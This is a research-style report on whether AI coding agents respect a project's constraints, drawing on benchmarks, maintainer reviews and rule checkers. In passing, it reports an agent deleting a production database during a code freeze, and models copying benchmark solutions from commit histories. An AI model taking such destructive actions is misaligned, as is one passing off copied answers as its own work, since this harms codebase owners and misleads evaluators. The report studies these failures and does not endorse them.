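# How far AI coding agents can be trusted to respect a codebase's constraints

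## What a codebase's constraints are, and what trusting an agent with them means

An AI coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading a software project's files, editing them and executing commands, until it judges a task done. Developers give agents bug reports and feature requests and get changed code back. The project's owners usually require more than working code. A constraint is anything that limits which working changes to a repository (a project's files and their saved history) the owners will accept, or how those changes may be made. Some constraints are small, such as rules for wording a commit message, the note saved with each change. Others protect customer data. A violation occurs when a constraint applies and the agent does not meet it, even if the code works.

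The strongest AI models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to figures that the evaluation nonprofit METR updated in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026; reported in Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) showed that AI can also rebuild entire programs without access to the original source code. AI lags on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

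### How an agent produces a change

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the user's request and a set of standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory, or writes a closing message, which ends the loop. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. In an everyday example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a developer wants failing tests fixed, so the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again.

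In this basic form, nothing in the loop compares the result with the project's rules. The model's own last message ends the job.

The harness (some papers call it a scaffold) also determines which rules the model is given, so the same model may have a rule in one harness that it lacks in another. Codex adds a description of file permissions and network access to the prompt before the user's request, along with instructions on when to ask before running a command. Claude Code loads a context file, CLAUDE.md, where a team can write down its conventions. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost.

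An agent leaves two records. The diff lists the lines the change adds and removes, and the trajectory contains everything the agent read, ran, edited and said. Claude Code, for instance, writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, outside the repository.

Normally only the diff is passed on. The agent or its user opens a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it enters the main code. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the requirements that owners can set on that hosting site. They can require automated checks, which typically run the tests and the code formatter, and a number of approving reviews from people with write access. They can also require approval from the designated owner of any code the change touches. GitHub records the state of the diff at approval and, if the owners choose, cancels the approval when the diff later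 changes. GitHub says it applies two more rules to pull requests from Copilot, its own agent. The person who asked for the work cannot supply one of the required approvals, and automated workflows wait by default until a person starts them. None of these rules requires anyone to open the trajectory.

### Five kinds of constraint

How much this matters depends on the evidence needed to check a constraint. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) sorts project rules by that evidence. For most rules, a checker needs only the final files or the commit message. Checking that every bug fix has a test that failed before the fix requires comparing the code before and after. Checking a rule about procedure requires the agent's trajectory, because two agents can produce identical patches when only one of them followed the rule. Some standards exist only in a reviewer's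 judgment.

Dang and colleagues took 823 mandatory rules from 12 open-source projects. Checking compliance required only the final output for 684 of them, the comparison for 66, and the trajectory for 73. But in runs that fixed the issue, 50.3% of the violations were in the trajectory, so a review of the diff is less thorough than the rule counts suggest.

Constraints fall into five kinds, according to where a newcomer would have to look for them.

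| Kind | Example | Where to find it | Can the diff alone show a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written project rule | Every code change comes with a changelog entry | Contribution guides, developer documentation, configuration, context files | Usually, to a reader who knows the rule; rules about procedure need the trajectory |
| Unwritten design decision | Certain methods pass exceptions up to their callers and do not catch them | Mostly old code review discussions | Often, but only to a reader who knows the decision |
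| Convention visible only in code | New text-handling code repairs malformed input as the existing code does | The existing code and its comments | Only beside the code that sets the pattern |
| Instruction given with the task | Edit one directory only, and reproduce the bug before fixing it | The request itself | Limits on files, yes; the order of work, no |
| Ban on an action | Leave the production database alone | Permission settings, context files, the request, or a team announcement | No, if the action leaves the files unchanged |

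The changelog example comes from Jinja, a Python library for page templates. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the model Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to one of Jinja's filters. The model wrote tests, updated the documentation inside the code and marked the version in which the behaviour changed. All 171 functional checks passed, but the patch lacked the changelog entry that the contribution guide also requires. This violation is easy to overlook because it shows up as a file missing from the diff.

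Design decisions are harder to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for them in the review threads of past pull requests for *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, which is also the source of the example about exceptions. A comment in these threads may mix several decisions, and discussion of the same decision may be spread across several pull requests. A diff that catches an exception in the wrong place looks like ordinary careful programming to anyone who hasn't read the discussion.

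The convention about malformed input comes from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units language models process. Its existing code catches an error that certain broken Unicode characters cause, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. He and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash add a way of encoding text in chunks. The patch preserved the repair on the old path, as the task description required, but the new path called the same encoder without it. All 18 functional checks passed here too, though this omission, unlike a missing changelog entry, could expose users to the error. No document stated that new paths need the repair, so an agent or reviewer had to infer it from the old path.

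Task instructions often include some requirements that a diff can confirm and others that it can't. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who tells the agent to stay within files under common/crypto/, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a regression test (one that would catch the bug if it came back) before reporting completion. The diff shows which files changed and whether a test exists, but only the trajectory shows whether the agent reproduced the bug first.

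When a constraint bans an action, the diff may contain no evidence that the agent violated it. A command that deletes live data can leave the repository unchanged, and the data is already gone by the time a reviewer sees the pull request.

### A patch that passes every test and breaks a rule

In one run from Dang and colleagues' SWE-CC benchmark, an agent fixed an issue in Django, a Python framework for building websites, with a patch that passed the full test suite. But the patch included an assertion of the form `assertTrue(all(...))`. Under Django's *Coding style*, contributors should test boolean values with `assertIs` and an explicit `True` or `False`, so that the test checks the actual value and not its "truthiness".

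Truthiness is the way Python treats many values as true or false in a condition. Charette (2018) pointed out in *Is assertIs being misused in Tutorial Part 5?* that assertTrue(42) passes, as do assertFalse(0) and assertFalse(None). An assertIs test against True passes only if the value is True itself. If a method that should return True starts returning a number by mistake, the assertIs test will fail, but an assertTrue test may still pass.

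In this particular patch the looser form did no harm. Python's built-in all() returns only True or False, so the two assertions would pass and fail in the same cases. Django's contributors debated roughly this question, whether the rule should apply when it makes no difference, in the forum thread *Clarifying assertIs style guideline*. One participant who finds assertIs less elegant still wanted to keep the rule without exceptions, because exceptions would make work for reviewers and start debates over which values count as booleans. A rigid rule is unambiguous, the participant argued, and a lint check (a program that scans source text for forbidden patterns) could enforce it. The same post credits assertIs with catching many subtle bugs. So the rule has a purpose even where it doesn't change the result, and it is up to the project whether to allow exceptions.

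A functional test could not have caught this violation, because it runs code and compares results, and here the results were identical. A reviewer who knew the rule would have seen the problem in one line of the diff, but without that knowledge they would probably have approved the change.

### Trust as an estimate

Trust in an agent is an estimate of how likely its change is to meet every applicable constraint, given the specific task, harness and checks. The person deciding how much of the codebase to hand over weighs that estimate against the harm a violation would cause.

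An agent is much less likely to meet every constraint in a task than to meet any given one. The best combination that Zhu and colleagues measured, the model Claude Opus 4.8 in the harness Cline, met 70.1% of individual constraints but met all of a task's constraints in only 19.0% of tasks. The tasks have about eight constraints each. If an agent met each one independently with probability 0.7, it would meet all eight in 0.7⁸, or about 6%, of tasks. The real figure is higher, probably because failures cluster in some tasks and because some tasks have fewer constraints.

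Checks raise the estimate only to the extent that they can detect the violations in question. In an invented example, 60 of 100 changes meet every constraint. If the functional tests catch none of the other 40, as with the assertIs patch, passing them leaves the estimate at 60%. If a lint check then stops half of the 40 and no good changes, 60 of the remaining 80 meet every constraint, which raises the estimate to 75% even though the agent hasn't changed.

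A single success rate for a model can't show how far to trust it with a codebase's constraints, because success varies with the task and constraints vary with the project. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated coding agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves its models. Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask, another Python web framework, forbids one, so an agent that always includes the number follows Django's rule but breaks Flask's.

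How well an agent follows the rules also depends on its set-up. In experiments by Dang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna met 51.8% of the applicable rules in one harness and 55.3% in another when it had only the location of the project's documentation. Collecting the rules in a local file raised its score in the first harness to 67.6%. That gain of 15.8 points is larger than the 9.5-point gap between the best and worst of the four models in the original set-up. For Kimi K2.5 in the same harness, however, the file added 1.0 point. The model matters, but its effect depends on the set-up, so a figure from one combination may not hold for another.

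The harm from a violation can outweigh all of this. If *p* is the probability that a change meets every constraint and *L* is the loss from a violation that slips through, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*, and an extra check is worthwhile when it reduces that loss by more than the effort it takes. A *p* of 0.9 is tolerable when the violation is a missing changelog entry that takes someone a minute to fix, but reckless for commands that can reach live systems, where an agent has already dropped a production database during a code freeze. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between file edits, which Claude Code can rewind, and changes to databases, outside services or deployments, which it can't.

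## Reading a benchmark score

Most people's first evidence about *p* is a published benchmark score, which has usually come from SWE-bench Verified. The score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks in which the agent's change passes the functional tests. It tends to be higher than the share of changes a project's owners would accept.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Each of the 500 tasks comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that developers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests used for grading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of these tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass on code that fixes the issue. Tests in the second set, called regression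 tests, pass on the old code and must still pass afterward, which checks that the fix hasn't broken something else. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes.

The grader runs the code without analyzing the diff, so a patch that reuses the project's existing helper function gets the same grade as one that pastes in a second copy of it, if the two patches behave alike.

The agent's own tests don't affect the grade. The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark independently. Its *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the prompt forbids models from modifying the tests, because the project's own tests will grade the result. The Django patch with the loose assertion would get full marks, since the assertion was in a test.

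### Scores near the ceiling

*SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results table that the testing firm Vals AI dated 1 September, ranks Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro second at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol third at 96.2%. All three ran in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. First and third place differ by four of the 500 tasks. The standard error of a 97% score on 500 tasks is about 0.8 points (√(0.97 × 0.03 / 500)), so a different 500 tasks of the same kind could easily produce a different order. Vals AI now labels the benchmark as archived.

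Scores this high are also a little suspicious, because some of the tasks ought to be nearly impossible. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests require implementation details that the issue never mentions. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that doesn't use it fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests cover behaviour outside the description. A task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, describes one bug, but its tests cover three because the original pull request fixed all three. Another 5.1% had assorted other problems.

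OpenAI considers the 82 flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. Yet Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in the whole benchmark, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Better guessing may explain some of these passes, but memory is a likely explanation for many of them. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

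OpenAI then looked for contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data. It used GPT-5 to probe three other models for up to 15 turns per task, and all three reproduced original fixes or task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the exact pattern that fixed a username check. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the changed code word for word. GPT-5 had been given the solutions and could have leaked hints, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the effect on scores is uncertain.

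Contamination can also make an agent look better at following a project's conventions than it is. A model that has memorized the accepted patch can reproduce where the maintainers put the code and what they named things, which it can't do for a private codebase that wasn't in its training data.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents reviewed the tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and identified 200 broken ones. Engineers, five to a task, identified 249. Some faults raise scores because the tests cover too little of the requested feature, so an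 incomplete fix can pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the tasks.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a fix that hides the original history until grading and leaves the agent a single starting commit. The agent therefore also loses the earlier commits, from which a human contributor could learn the project's habits. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it removes only the history that came after the issue.

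### What maintainers made of patches that passed

Even with fair tests and a clean history, a benchmark score doesn't show whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests and decide, hypothetically, whether to merge each one. Two were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

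The main analysis counts a patch as a success only if it passed the benchmark's tests and a maintainer would merge it, so any patch that failed the tests counts as rejected. METR checked this assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found that valid work had failed the tests on only one issue.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR measured how often the four maintainers would reject work that their projects had already accepted. It resubmitted 47 merged human patches, and the maintainers accepted about 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. The test-based scores need no such correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

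On the adjusted scale, the test-based scores were on average 24.2 points higher than the maintainers' (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. For example, suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge its work on 24%, a raw gap of 36 points. The adjustment divides 24 by 0.68, which raises the maintainers' figure to about 35% and reduces the gap to about 25 points.

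The adjusted figure is suitable for comparing agents with human contributors, provided that arbitrary refusals affect human and AI patches equally. The raw figure is more useful for predicting how much of an agent's work reviewers will send back at first review, since arbitrary refusals take up time too.

The maintainers refused a third of the already merged human patches, which may seem too strict, but they rated the human patches, on average, about 90% of the way to something they could merge. Even when METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were only about half of their test-based scores.

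Broken rules account for only part of the gap. Reviewers could reject a patch for failing at its core function, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality, which includes departures from the project's standards. The first two are functional failures that the tests missed. The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, patches whose only fault was quality replaced many test failures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

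The gap also differed by project: 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's unclear whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's own strictness. Either way, the average gap of 24.2 points is a poor estimate for any particular codebase.

It is unclear whether the gap is widening. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test-based ones, but this difference has a standard error of 5.5 and is significant only at the 10% level. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test-based ones.

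METR does not treat its result as a limit on what models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise after a review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. The reviewers worked without the automated checks that normally accompany a pull request. They also ignored missing tests at METR's request, which favoured the agents. All the runs used one harness and one benchmark, and the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

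Newer models show a similar split on Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from Snorkel AI. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives two figures for each model. The basic solve rate leaves out design preferences, and the "tasteful" solve rate includes them, along with a taste judge's score. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate of the four models listed, 56.8%, but the lowest tasteful rate, 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 went from 46.5% to 29.1%, so the choice of grader can reverse a ranking. The tasks and grading differ from METR's, so this is not a replication, but it suggests that the problem outlasted the 2025 models.

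### Grading whether a change could be merged

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, is designed to turn a maintainer's review into a repeatable grade. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short request plus the kind of testing and style guidance a project might put in AGENTS.md, and has to infer the rest.

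Each task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Some are blockers, meaning that failing them would stop a merge, and the others cover less serious quality issues. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and shell commands run the build and lint checks. FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail, since a test that passes there wouldn't have caught the bug. A scope check limits which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model judges whether the diff follows conventions and is well designed. On complex tasks, another model adapts the tests to the agent's choice of names and error wording, to avoid unfair failures like the one in the pylint task.

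One task in the C++ project jsonschema is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it wherever the program prints a warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the standard error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but a blocker requires the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING()` because someone may later change where the function sends its output, which would split the message. The request doesn't state this requirement explicitly. A reviewer on another project might have merged the patch and tidied it up afterwards, but under this rubric it scores zero.

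A run that fails any blocker scores zero, and a run that clears them all scores the weighted share of the rubric it satisfied. The average score therefore can't exceed the share of runs that cleared every blocker. For example, a model that clears them all in half its runs and averages 90% on the rubric in those runs scores 45% overall. A score of 45% implies that at least 45% of runs had no fault the maintainer considered disqualifying.

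At launch in June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in late October, introduced a harder version with 43% more blocking criteria and reference solutions that change 67% more files than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one code path and a sibling path has the same bug, the agent should fix both. These are the scores at each model's best reasoning effort.

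| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Kimi K3 scored 93.4% on SWE-bench Verified in the Vals AI table and 17.7% on FrontierCode 2.0. FrontierCode's tasks are harder and its grading is stricter, so conventions and design explain only part of the difference. Kimi K3's FrontierCode score is well under half the leaders', but a buyer who had seen only the older benchmark would have thought it nearly equal to them.

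Cognition has a commercial interest in these results, since its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes its own model with a score on version 1.1. Version 2.0 doesn't appear to favour that model, whose score fell by 26.1 points, about as much as the score of Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from. A harder problem is that the tasks are private, which protects them from contamination but keeps outsiders from auditing the rubrics as OpenAI's engineers audited SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but that figure comes from Cognition's own analysis.

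### A procedure for reading a published score

1. Find out which tasks the score covers. The reported GPT-5 result on SWE-bench Verified used 477 of the 500 tasks, and Epoch AI uses 484. Compare the size of the tasks with the work you have in mind, since the human patches in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average. Then look for an audit. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements its tests assume, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. Without these, a lead of a few points is weak grounds for choosing a model.

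2. Identify the harness and what the agent could reach from it. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly with no change to the models. Check whether the agent could see later commits or search the internet for the fix. FrontierCode 1.1 gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use.

3. Ask who or what graded the work. If only tests did, the score covers behaviour and leaves the project's rules unmeasured. If a rubric or a language model did, find out who wrote the criteria and which of them can fail a patch. A few benchmarks, such as SWE-CC from Dang and colleagues, grade compliance with written rules directly.

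4. Check how many attempts the score allows. Snorkel AI (2026) distinguishes tasks solved on a single trial (pass@1), on at least one of three (pass@3) and on all three (pass^3). An agent that succeeds 60% of the time, independently on each trial, would score 60%, 94% and 22% on these measures. The 94% is relevant only to someone who can reliably pick out the good attempt. Look at the cost too, because FrontierCode averages five runs but reports the reasoning effort at which the model did best, which may be more than you plan to pay for.

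5. Compare the age of the repositories' code with the age of the model. SWE-bench dates from 2023, so its original fixes were public long before today's models existed. Scores on private code avoid most of this problem, though they are still scarce. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a best result of 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, on codebases licensed from companies. With 640 runs spread over eight configurations and ten tasks, that is about 31 successes in 80 runs. Ten tasks are too few to support a general estimate, but a team with a private repository can run the same kind of test on its own recently closed issues.

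## Testing an agent against a project's written rules

A team that tries an agent on its own closed issues can use its existing tests to see whether the code works, but it needs separate checks to see whether the agent followed the contribution guide. Dang and colleagues built such checks for SWE-CC, their benchmark of the 12 open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified, and a team can follow the same procedure for its own project. The procedure turns each rule into a checker, a short program that reads the record of a run and reports whether the rule was met, violated or not applicable. The checkers don't use a language model, so the same run always gets the same verdicts. A laptop can grade a run in about 0.2 seconds.

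### From a sentence in the guide to a checker

The first step is to collect the documents. Dang and colleagues started at each project's page for contributors, followed the site navigation, and kept any page with a rule that the diff, the commit message or the agent's files could break. They also searched the repositories for files that no page links to, such as pull request templates and instructions for coding agents. They read the templates as raw text because web pages hide comments, which often contain the templates' instructions, and without its comment a rule can seem to mean the opposite of what was intended.

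One of the collected pages was *Development Workflow Process*, the contributor guide of SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. It tells contributors writing a commit message to "Keep the first line 71 characters or less" and to limit later lines to 78. The first-line limit lets the project's one-line log show each summary without wrapping.

The second step is to split the text into single rules. The SymPy sentence contains two obligations, so it becomes two rules. Each rule has a precondition, which states when it applies, and a required behaviour. For the first rule, the precondition is that the agent creates a commit, and the required behaviour is a commit message whose first line has at most 71 characters. Claude Opus 5 split the text and saved the original sentence and its context with every rule. One of the researchers compared each rule with its source. The 12 projects yielded 1,759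 rules.

Dang and colleagues then filtered the rules, keeping a rule only if the run produces evidence about it and the documentation makes clear what would count as a failure. They excluded rules about review discussions, since the test has none, and matters of taste such as SymPy's request for good commit messages. They also excluded duplicates and rules that depend on facts outside the run. For example, SymPy asks first-time contributors to add their names to a file, but nothing in the run shows whether this is someone's first contribution. This left 989 rules. They then dropped 166 recommendations, leaving 823 mandatory rules.

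The 71-character rule passes both filters because a program can measure the line and the guide gives an exact limit with no exceptions. Django has an almost identical limit of 72 characters, but Dang and colleagues classed it as a recommendation because Django's documentation allows deviations. So a rule's wording may not show whether it is mandatory. A team testing an agent on its own project can ask whoever enforces the rule.

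The fourth step is to write the checker. For SymPy's rule, a simplified version might look like this:

```python
def first_line_length(commits):
    if not commits:
        return "not applicable"
    if all(len(c.first_line) <= 71 for c in commits):
        return "met"
    return "violated"
```

The precondition, which selects the actions a rule applies to, is easy to get wrong. If a project bans force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history, the checker has to select every push and then look for the force option. If it selected only force-pushes, it could record violations but never compliance. A checker also has to exclude code that the agent isn't responsible for, so SWE-CC's formatting checkers grade only the lines the agent changed.

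The last step is to test the checker on three cases, one for each result. For the SymPy rule, it should return "met" for a 41-character line, "violated" for a 93-character line, and "not applicable" for a run without a commit. Lines of 71 and 72 characters are also worth testing, because a checker that mistakenly required fewer than 71 would still pass the first three tests. These tests show only that the checker matches its author's reading of the rule, so someone else should compare it with the original sentence.

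### Triggering rate and compliance rate

An agent triggers a rule when its work meets the rule's precondition. The triggering rate is the share of the project's rules that the agent triggers. The compliance rate is the share of triggered rules that the agent follows, excluding any for which the run provides too little evidence to decide.

The compliance rate can mislead on its own, because an agent that does less triggers fewer rules. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a one-line commit with no pull request text triggers 6 rules and meets all of them, or 100%. A fuller submission, which most maintainers would presumably prefer, includes a commit body, a pull request description and a release note. It triggers 24 rules and meets 23, or 96%.

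### What four models did

SWE-bench Verified tasks require only a patch. Dang and colleagues extended all 500 so that the agent also had to make a commit, write a pull request description, and add tests and documentation where the change called for them. They tested four models in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. They gave the agent a link to the project's guidelines in half the runs and a local file listing the rules in the other half, and always told it in the prompt to read them before starting. Testing every combination on all 500 tasks took 8,000 runs.

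| Model | Harness | Resolve rate, link | Compliance, link | Compliance, rules file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | mini-SWE-agent | 78.6% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenHands | 86.6% | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 80.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenHands | 78.4% | 56.3% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 93.4% | 61.3% | 67.7% |
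| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenHands | 94.4% | 63.8% | 71.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 74.6% | 55.9% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenHands | 76.2% | 57.2% | 62.4% |

With the link, agents resolved 74.6–94.4% of the tasks but followed only 51.8–63.8% of the rules. The resolve rate is a poor guide to compliance. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenHands resolved about 10 points more tasks than Kimi K2.5 but followed slightly fewer rules.

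Dang and colleagues report two violation rates, 43.1% and 34.1%. The first is 100% minus the average compliance rate with the link, 56.9%. The second is the average number of violations per resolved run, 7.7, divided by the average number of triggered rules, 22.6. But the checkers couldn't check all of those rules, because some require a type checker or a test run in the project's full environment. The counts by category imply that the checkers gave a result for about 18 rules per run, and 7.7 out of 18 is about 43%. The 34.1% rate effectively counts every unchecked rule as followed, so 43.1% is the better figure.

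About half of the violations in resolved runs show up only in the trajectory, as when an agent commits without first running the test suite. The share is probably smaller for someone who supervises their own agent. Dang and colleagues put rules about disclosing AI use in the trajectory-only group because a checker needs the trajectory to know how the work was done. A supervisor already knows that and can see in the pull request that the disclosure is missing.

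### Not finding a rule and not following it

An agent may break a rule because it never read it or despite having read it. The runs with a link to the guidelines mostly show the first problem. Agents tried to fetch them in only 28.9% of these runs, despite being explicitly told to, and retrieved any text in only 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off long output or the agent mishandled unusual characters. GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenHands did best, retrieving text in 43.2% of runs, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K2.5 never exceeded 1%. The compliance rates with a link therefore largely reflect the agents' habits in fetching the guidelines.

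The local file removed most of this obstacle. Agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and almost all of its text reached the model. Compliance rose by an average of about 8.75 points, and no resolve rate changed by more than two points, so the rules didn't interfere with fixing the issue. Kimi K2.5 in mini-SWE-agent opened the file in only 42.6% of runs, which probably explains why its compliance rose by just one point.

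Even with the rules in a context file, agents still broke about a third of those that the checkers could decide. The file lowered the violation rate by 8.75 percentage points from 43.1%, or about a fifth. The remaining violations happened even though the rules were usually in the model's context. This may be a harsh test of whether a model can follow a rule it has been given, since SymPy alone has 142 mandatory rules and few of them matter to any one task.

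### Which rules agents keep and break

The next table shows average compliance across the four models in OpenHands. The order in mini-SWE-agent was similar.

| Kind of rule | Example | Link | Rules file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | Do not raise Python's bare `Exception` class | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Specialized changes | Keep data files in the repository under about 100 kB | 72.8% | 69.3% |
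| Tests and test style | Name test files in a set pattern | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Git and commit conventions | Write commit subjects in the past tense | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Documentation | Give every public function a description | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Code quality | Pass the project's formatters and lint checks | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Pull request and release details | Add a changelog entry | 39.6% | 58.9% |
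| AI-assisted contributions | Disclose the AI tools used | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Models already write conventional Python, so supplying the style rules made little difference. Supplying rules helped most with commit conventions, a gain of 26.7 points. An agent mostly needs to be aware of these conventions, which are easy to follow but hard to guess because they vary between projects. For instance, SymPy forbids a full stop at the end of the first line of a commit message, while Django requires one.

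Agents complied least, by a wide margin, with the rules on AI-assisted contributions. These rules accounted for an estimated 40% or slightly less of all violations in the runs with a link, based on multiplying each category's violation rate by its number of graded rules. Without them, average compliance would have been about 67%. Eighteen checkers, most of them in this category, concern something only a human can do, such as certifying that a person has read and understood the change, so an agent working alone can't honestly satisfy them. A company that has no rules on AI-assisted contributions for its own code should expect better compliance than the headline figure.

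He et al. found a similar split in their 121 tasks, using different projects and checks. Without extra guidance, the three models they tested met 88–96% of the norms about how the code behaves, such as keeping public interfaces compatible. They met only 25–34% of the norms about what should accompany a change, which include tests, documentation and changelog entries. The best of the three, DeepSeek V4 Flash, passed the functional tests on 59.5% of the tasks, but it both passed those tests and met every applicable norm on only four of the 121 tasks (3.3%).

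SWE-CC shows little about work other than fixing bugs. Its runs never triggered 304 of its 823 rules, including 81 of the 107 on specialized changes. Many of SymPy's rules in that category govern how to retire an old function, which a bug fix rarely involves. A team that plans to give an agent migrations or new features should therefore test it on those tasks.

### How far to rely on these numbers

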